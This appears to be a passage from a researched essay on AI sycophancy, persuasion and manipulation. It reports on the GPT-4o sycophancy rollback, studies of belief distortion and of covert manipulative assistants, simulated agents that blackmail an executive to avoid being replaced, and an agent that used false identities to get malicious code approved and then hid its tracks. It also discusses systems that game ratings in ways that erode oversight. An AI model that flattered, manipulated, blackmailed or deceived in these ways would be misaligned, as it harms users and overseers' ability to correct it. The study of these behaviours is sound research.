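OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal. The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings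 probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can favor flattery when combined. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If one change raises that share to 30%, the honest reply is still ahead, 7.1 to 6.9. If two such changes together raise it to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

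OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. This test tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so flattery that users enjoyed would have improved the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had seemed to like it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

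The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

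Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this would reduce flattery depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If users rated advice after seeing its results, advice that turned out badly would score lower. But if the company measures whether people keep using ChatGPT, a model could score higher by making them depend on its approval.

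### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

OpenAI's accounts don't show how many users came away with false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't. Or it could draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

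A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. They separately looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

| Distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
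| Value judgement | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at the rate for reality distortion, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% in those about software development.

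The researchers think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people may never notice it or may not return to tell Claude. The figures for potential distortion could be wrong in either direction. Claude models rated the conversations, and in a validation test over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's. But severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If the models wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe reality distortion cases.

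In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude validated what users already believed more often than it invented false information, which was rare. The beliefs it validated included being under surveillance and having a divine mission. Most of these users sought validation and built on Claude's answers, and their claims tended to become more elaborate as the conversation continued. In the cases of action distortion, users usually asked for the scripts and plans they received. Claude could have followed these requests without any incentive to change the users.

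### How users and a preference model rated the conversations

To study users' ratings and the trend over time, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to those in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when a user's actions or value judgements appeared to have been distorted, but the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret. Users can give a low rating when they notice a harm, but they may be grateful for a false belief because they think it is true.

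These ratings can't show that distortion caused the approval, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Conversations about personal subjects also became more common, but that can't fully explain the trend because the rate rose within those subjects too. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, though it continued gradually for months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any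 one cause.

Higher ratings matter for training only if they affect the reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a preference model, which predicts people's judgements. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply, such as a firm moral verdict for someone who asks Claude to decide for her. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

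The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result. Suppose 30% of replies are disempowering and N is 8. If the preference model always scored disempowering replies above safe ones, the selected reply would be disempowering about 94% of the time, because the chance that all eight are safe is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If it always scored them below safe ones, the selected reply would almost never be disempowering. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the rate would stay at 30%.

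With the standard preference model, raising N did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. On these prompts, then, the model did not reward such replies in the way that users' raw ratings seemed to, but it did little to discourage them either. This result is an average, so the model could have favoured disempowering replies in some kinds of conversation and disfavoured them in others. The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers found that the Claude model they used as a classifier sometimes classified similar replies differently.

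### What sycophantic answers do to people

Observational data can't separate a chatbot's effect on people from what they already believed, so researchers have also run controlled experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 chatbot models endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each of 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

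They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o in an eight-round chat. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

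| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, named source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the sycophantic version made people feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters from the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% from the sycophantic group. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason. Using a warmer tone or telling people that a human had written the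 reply made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, although they trusted the writer more when told it was human.

These effects can't all be attributed to flattery, because there was no neutral group. For the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title). Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. They measured whether people intended to apologise or use the chatbot again, not whether they later did.

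Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how a chatbot's agreement could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a person is trying to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The real rule is "three even numbers", but she suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tells a chatbot so. If the chatbot replies with 8-10-12, she may take this as new evidence, although the chatbot generated the example to fit her guess.

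The effect can be very large. If only numbers up to 20 are allowed, 1,000 sequences satisfy the real rule, and eight of those satisfy her narrower one. Suppose she starts out thinking the two rules are equally likely and assumes the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that satisfy whichever rule is correct. The chance of getting 8-10-12 is then one in eight if her rule is correct and one in 1,000 if the other is. By Bayes' theorem, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, she should now be more than 99% sure of the wrong rule. A chatbot that really did pick at random would contradict her rule 992 times in 1,000.

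Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. In their setup, people start with different guesses, and the share of people who hold each guess equals its probability given the evidence so far. If a chatbot gives each person an example drawn from their own guess, the average probability people assign to each guess stays the same. The group learns nothing about the truth, while repeated examples make each person more confident in their own guess.

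An experiment tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Each participant saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and stated their confidence, then received another sequence and repeated the process. The table shows how many had found the rule by the third round.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
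| Told to praise and validate the user | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

People were about five times as likely to find the rule with random examples as with the default model. The default model also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberate sycophancy did. But the difference between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it was not statistically significant. Flattery isn't needed to explain the default model's result, since a model that continues an obvious pattern could also choose examples that fit. People missed the rule slightly more often with the default model than with a model told to praise them, so removing the compliments might not help much.

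Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. They considered the sycophantic answers better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

Some people want flattering answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Users who were isolated or dealing with trauma often sought affirming replies for emotional support, while others worried about becoming addicted to them. People who post on such a forum are not typical users, but their accounts show that people may knowingly choose validation. By contrast, many participants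 in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

### Three possible origins

These effects don't show why a chatbot flatters people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* includes a purpose in its definition of sycophancy, describing a model that "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". Batista and Griffiths use a definition that leaves the cause open: a tendency to produce answers that match the user's beliefs. A model may flatter because it copied flattery from its training text, because flattery got good ratings during training, or because a company chose it to increase use.

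If a model only copied flattery from text, the flattery's effect on users is a side effect, like that of any other wording learned through text prediction. To test this, researchers could measure sycophancy after the model learns to predict text and after each later stage of training. Copying would explain any sycophancy in the first measurement. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, but their results can't show whether the flattery was copied, because developers had already tuned all of the models for users. The models endorsed users' actions more often than human advice-givers did, which suggests that they weren't simply imitating advice. But their training text probably also included sales copy, fan mail and other writing that flatters people more than advice does.

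The evidence that ratings select for sycophancy is stronger. People rated sycophantic answers higher in experiments, and the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to agree with simulated users who rewarded agreement. The GPT-4o update fits this explanation, but OpenAI changed several things at once. The reward it added for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback also can't have been the original cause, because Cheng and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 was already sycophantic. Earlier ratings could have contributed. OpenAI first described this feedback as part of its normal training but later called it an additional signal in this update, so outsiders can't tell how much the earlier versions had learned from it.

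OpenAI could test the role of ratings by training the same model with and without them, keeping everything else the same. Neither of its accounts reports such a comparison. The result may differ between companies because, as Anthropic's preference model illustrates, the reward doesn't necessarily reflect users' approval of an answer.

Even if ratings did select for flattery, some of its effects on beliefs could be side effects, as when the model trained by Williams and colleagues endorsed political views that users already held. But a user who suspects he was wrong in a quarrel might give a thumbs-up because the chatbot has persuaded him otherwise. The change in his belief would then have raised the score, so training on his rating would reward planned influence.

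The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that sycophantic answers make people feel more in the right and get higher ratings, but not how much the first effect contributes to the second. Researchers could test this by retraining a model on simulated users who enjoy agreement but never change their minds. If the retrained model stopped reassuring people who doubted themselves but still agreed with people who were already sure, that would suggest the original model reassured doubters because changing their minds raised its ratings.

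The third possibility is that a company chose flattery to get people to use its chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, since it encourages use. This gives companies a motive, but doesn't show that any of them acted on it. OpenAI says that it launched the April update because the people who tried it responded well, and that its testers had not specifically flagged sycophancy. The company could therefore have selected a more flattering model without anyone there wanting one. It withdrew the model within days, which is evidence against a plan to flatter people that much, although public criticism also gave it a commercial reason to withdraw it.

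Internal records would be better evidence of a company's motives. They could show whether staff had usage targets, whether anyone predicted that a more agreeable model would help meet them, and whether managers kept such a model after learning that it misled people. If all three are true, the company planned the influence, even if the model was only repeating phrases it had learned from text.

The three origins can combine. A model may learn flattering phrases from text and use them more after training on ratings, and the company may then keep that version because it does well in A/B tests. OpenAI said that its primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check. This suggests that something was already pushing the model towards flattery before the April update, but doesn't show what it was.

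## Chatbots trained to persuade and agents that pressure people

Flattery can change a user's mind even when nobody asked for that. Influence can also be planned, either because people train or tell a chatbot to change opinions, or because an agent with a different goal may pressure a person who stands in its way. In the first case a human decided that the system should influence people, while in the second the system used influence as a means to its goal without being told to. The second case is therefore better evidence of what models do when nobody has asked them to influence anyone.

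### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, which *Science* also published that year. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

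A model's persuasiveness depended a good deal on its instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a gain of 27%. Some techniques that campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, worked less well than only telling the model to be persuasive.

To train for persuasiveness, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a scoring model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points on average for open models, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Imitating the most successful past conversations,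 without the scoring model, made no significant difference. Hackenburg and colleagues report that training after the initial text prediction increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

The version with the scoring model is about as clear a case of planned influence as one could build, because it selects each reply for its predicted effect on the listener's opinion. Yet the procedure doesn't require the chatbot to reason about the person. When the researchers supplied the person's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and in some versions her age, gender and politics, the effect grew by only 0.4 points.

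Persuasiveness can also change when a developer updates a model for general use. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company intended the increase or whether it was a side effect of other changes.

The amount of information seems to explain much of the variation. Models that made more checkable claims persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with an additional shift of about 0.3 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by comparing leading models with several groups of people who are good at arguing, all of whom typed their messages to strangers.

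| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. Forty-three of them then trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because at 0.3 points per claim they would have gained only about half a point, which is too little for an experiment of this size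 to detect.

Restricting the AI to roughly human message length and speed had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because length, delay and the number of claims all changed together, this result doesn't show that making fewer claims removed the lead. However, participants' ratings of the argument's strength and of how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their ratings of feeling understood, as one would expect if the AI's advantage came from the information it gave.

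In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic. The researchers had told the model to persuade people with concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

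These results apply to text, where a fast writer has an advantage. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders could not use prepared passages. Participants were paid to take part in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes on political issues and 10 on donations, longer than most people would spend with a campaign's chatbot.

### False claims, and true ones that mislead

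In the 2025 trials, more persuasion generally came with less accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, a fact-checking model rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies with the scoring model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 6 or 7 (30%) would be inaccurate. The average was about 6 claims per conversation, of which about 1 (16%) was inaccurate.

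The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If that is right, the shift in opinion was planned, while the false beliefs people picked up were a side effect of rewarding the system for making many claims. In the comparison with human experts, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

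*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories chosen in the first three experiments as false. This makes conspiracy theories a harder test than most political issues, where both sides have plenty of true facts to use. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and, for conversations where the model argued for the theory, the share of its claims that a fact-checking model scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

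| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

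The researchers allowed the models to lie unless the instructions required accuracy. When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was on average about as good at spreading a theory as at refuting it, and its ordinary safeguards made no clear difference. However, large shifts toward disbelief were more common than large shifts toward belief. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

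Requiring the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against it almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. False claims therefore seem to help when the conclusion is false, presumably because there are fewer good true claims to choose from.

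The remaining 64% is the more awkward finding, because a model restricted to accurate statements can still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering and point out that a fact-checker who examines claims one at a time has nothing to flag. Instructing a model to be accurate therefore protects people less than it appears to, since the instruction covers individual sentences but not the conclusion they suggest together.

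OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to argue for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was instructed to, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average in those conversations. The other three leading models in the experiment mostly followed the instruction. The researchers had not changed GPT-5.2's training, so the difference must come from how OpenAI built it. A developer can evidently make a capable model that resists this particular instruction.

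People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. The share willing to post in support of a conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after people heard the case against it. The share rose by about 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, but this increase was not quite statistically significant. The posts were mock posts because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories.

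### How long the changes last

A month after the first of the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

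Belief in conspiracy theories could be reversed much sooner. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, people who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the model had misled them and went through its false claims in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19 points and ended nearly 6 points lower than before the experiment. The researchers provided this correction immediately, but someone who meets a deceptive chatbot elsewhere may never get one.

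A change that lasts ten months is more than politeness towards the experimenter, but most of the change in these trials was temporary. The trials tested one or a few conversations, so they don't show how a chatbot could affect someone who talks to it every day.

### Assistants that conceal their aim

The participants in these trials were arguing about politics and could see which side their partner was on. Someone who asks an assistant which product to buy has less reason to be on guard. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional difficulties, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group consulted a neutral assistant, a second consulted an assistant instructed to steer them covertly towards a harmful option, and a third consulted one with the same instructions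 and a list of psychological tactics.

With the covert assistant, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions and 42% of the emotional ones. With the neutral assistant, the figures were about 30% (the paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8%) and 12.8%. Adding the list of tactics did not change these rates. Most participants still found the covert assistants helpful.

Sabour and his co-authors conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm and that no expertise is needed. That holds for someone who wants to build such an assistant. But the simpler assistant was also instructed to influence people covertly, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with an ordinary commercial goal would start manipulating customers by itself. The assistant with the list used diversion and urgency more often for purchases, and pleasant feelings and guilt more often for emotional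 difficulties. This choice of tactics shows some sensitivity to the situation, though a model could have learned from ordinary text which kind of appeal goes with which subject.

Planning to influence a particular person requires some forecast of how she will react. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of how well language models can make such forecasts. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing, while some versions of it pursued a hidden aim such as making the user more dependent on AI. Other language models then tried to predict from the conversations how far each person's belief had moved. Their predictions had a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.5 with the actual changes, so they accounted for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the variation. Ratings from existing methods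 for spotting manipulative tactics had no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed.

In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. Before every reply, the agent had to plan explicitly by reasoning about the person's latest message and choosing at most one tactic, and it had to back off if the person resisted. For about half of the participants, the interface flagged manipulative replies from the third one onwards and explained the tactic and the aim behind it.

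People who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the agent's position, while those who saw them moved 3.3 points. The 12-point difference is solid because people were randomly assigned to see the warnings. The 15.3-point shift is less certain because there was no neutral agent for comparison, and the topics offered were those people had rated lowest. Some of those ratings would probably have risen anyway when people were asked again. Warnings did not help people who used biased writing aids in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and Naaman. The warnings here may have worked because they pointed to particular words as the person read them.

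They also depended on information that the interface took from the agent's own plan, which no outsider would have. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. So a written plan can reveal an intention that the finished reply does not. But the agent wrote its plans because it was instructed to, so they show that a model can take a person's reactions into account, but not that it would do so unasked.

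### When a person stands in the way

In 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers worked as agents in a simulated company. Each model learned from the company's emails that a fictional executive planned to replace it, and also found something damaging about his private life. Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he dropped the plan, though nobody had told them to threaten anyone.

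A threat works only through the reaction it provokes, and in their written reasoning the models often described the secret as leverage over the executive's decision, sometimes after acknowledging that blackmail was wrong. This appears to be planned influence that the models worked out for themselves. However, the researchers had designed the scenario so that the secret was available and there were few alternatives. A model trained on many thrillers might produce a threat because such stories usually include one. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making the executive unable to stop the replacement. A model that was reasoning towards a goal should then leave him alone.

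Claude Opus 4 made the threat far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. But these remarks may not reflect what drove its choice, and the same is true of the scratchpad of the therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained.

A case outside a simulation followed in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a difficult cybersecurity exercise. The agents had open internet access, and some of the developers' safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

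In the most serious case, an agent tried to get a public software project to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several false identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

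AISI describes the deception as "a by-product of pursuing the task", meaning that nobody had told the agent to deceive. In the terms used here, it was planned influence, not a side effect. The false identities served only to change what the maintainer thought of the code, so the agent would have had no reason to invent them if his approval had been certain. This inference rests on what the agent did, so it would stand even if the agent's written reasoning were unreliable. The agent's change of approach after the challenge also looks more like the poker player than the dog that whines at the door, although a single episode can't rule out a learned routine.

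It is less clear whether the agent knew its targets were real. The technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes them as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". AISI says its evidence on whether the agent believed it was in a fictional test is mixed so far. If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, it still planned to influence him, but the incident would be weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person.

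The conditions also make ten runs in 122 a poor guide to how often such behavior would happen elsewhere. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it appear impossible to finish without going beyond the exercise, though agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave well. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

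The agents' pressure on the simulated executive and the real maintainer was aimed at a particular decision, and it did not require a lasting change in either man's values. The maintainer had to believe in the false identities only until he approved the code. The feed in the opening example, by contrast, gains only if its user stays partisan long enough for the later clicks to outnumber those it gave up. An agent that needed the same person's approval every week would have more to gain from increasing his general trust in it.

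## Why planned influence is judged more serious, and the case against

Some AI systems benefit from the changes they cause, like the feed that shows dull posts to harden a user's views and the agent that invents identities to get its code approved. Many safety researchers consider such planned influence more serious than a side effect of the same size. Four arguments support that ranking, though some fit the cases described so far better than others.

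### Finding another way when one is blocked

If changing people raises a system's score and developers block one way of doing it, further training may find another, because changing people would still raise the score. This doesn't apply to side effects, which training doesn't reward. For example, if a music app makes listeners more alike by favoring popular songs, developers can re-rank it to give those songs less space, and nothing in its training rewards having the same effect by other means.

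The booking model trained by Williams and colleagues fits the argument, since with a filter in place it stopped making false claims about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking. The agent in AISI's incident report also fits, since it considered starting again under a new name after someone challenged it. By contrast, when Holzleitner and colleagues re-ranked film recommendations to counter popularity bias, a side effect, the bias stayed lower through all 50 rounds of retraining.

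Planned influence may be easier to deal with than a side effect, because developers who know where the incentive comes from can remove the reward for it, unless the company's income depends on that reward. In the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, context swapping nearly ended cooperation because the agents no longer benefited from it. A side effect has no reward to remove. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users' preferences kept drifting after training stopped rewarding the system for the change.

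### Stronger systems and longer horizons

A system that searches better will find more ways to influence people, and one trained to maximize reward over a longer period has more time to make up the reward it loses by using slower ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al.) proves a version of this for a simple setting. A person has two possible sets of preferences, and one action switches her permanently from the first to the second. If the system can get more reward per step, on average, after the switch than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch, however much reward it loses at first.

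In the opening example, if later clicks count as much as early ones, the hundred dull posts lose 10 clicks in total, and each post after them gets 0.3 more clicks than general news would. The detour therefore increases total clicks if developers score the feed over at least 134 posts.

The proof doesn't imply that a longer horizon always makes influence worse. A longer horizon can reduce clickbait, and Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm in preliminary tests of longer conversations.

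Side effects can also grow with capability. If a chatbot's account of a strike is slightly slanted, a more persuasive model may change readers' views more with the same slant, even though its training doesn't reward the change. The argument is good evidence that planned influence will get worse as optimisation improves, but it gives no reason to expect side effects to stay small.

### Singling people out

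A system rewarded for changing people can focus on those whose reactions bring the most reward. The clearest case is the therapy model that targeted 2% of its users but scored normally on standard tests.

Measuring the average shift in opinion can miss harm concentrated in a few users. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 40 points on a 100-point opinion scale and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is 0.8 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a randomised trial would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A slant that moved every user by 0.8 points would produce the same average while barely affecting any of them.

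But side effects can be just as concentrated. Sharma and colleagues rated very few conversations as having severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. There is no evidence that Claude had learned to seek out the users in those conversations, but a survey of average users would still miss them.

Planned targeting does make testing harder in one respect, because the trigger can be anything that happens to correlate with a reaction the model is rewarded for. For example, the therapy model learned to encourage the harmful urges of users whose favourite colour was red. A tester can guess that a chatbot might mishandle delusions and write a test for that, but is unlikely to think of testing for favourite colours.

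### Damage to the judgement that corrects the system

People correct AI systems by rating answers, complaining, and voting for rules. If a system scores higher when it changes the judgements behind those actions, the evidence of a fault can disappear as the fault gets worse.

Carroll and his co-authors give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. Judged by a satisfaction survey, the assistant would have succeeded, though Alice would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

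Experiments by Wen and colleagues show part of this in real evaluators, who approved more wrong answers after the models had trained on a flawed stand-in for human judgement. Side effects can also distort the evidence of a system's accuracy. Adomavicius and colleagues found that displayed star ratings pull people's own ratings towards them, which makes a recommender look more accurate than it is.

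A model retrained on the ratings of people it has misled is rewarded for misleading them more effectively, whereas training doesn't strengthen the influence of displayed star ratings. This is the strongest of the four arguments because every remedy, from better filters to shorter horizons, depends on someone noticing that the system needs one.

### Harm that no system has to plan

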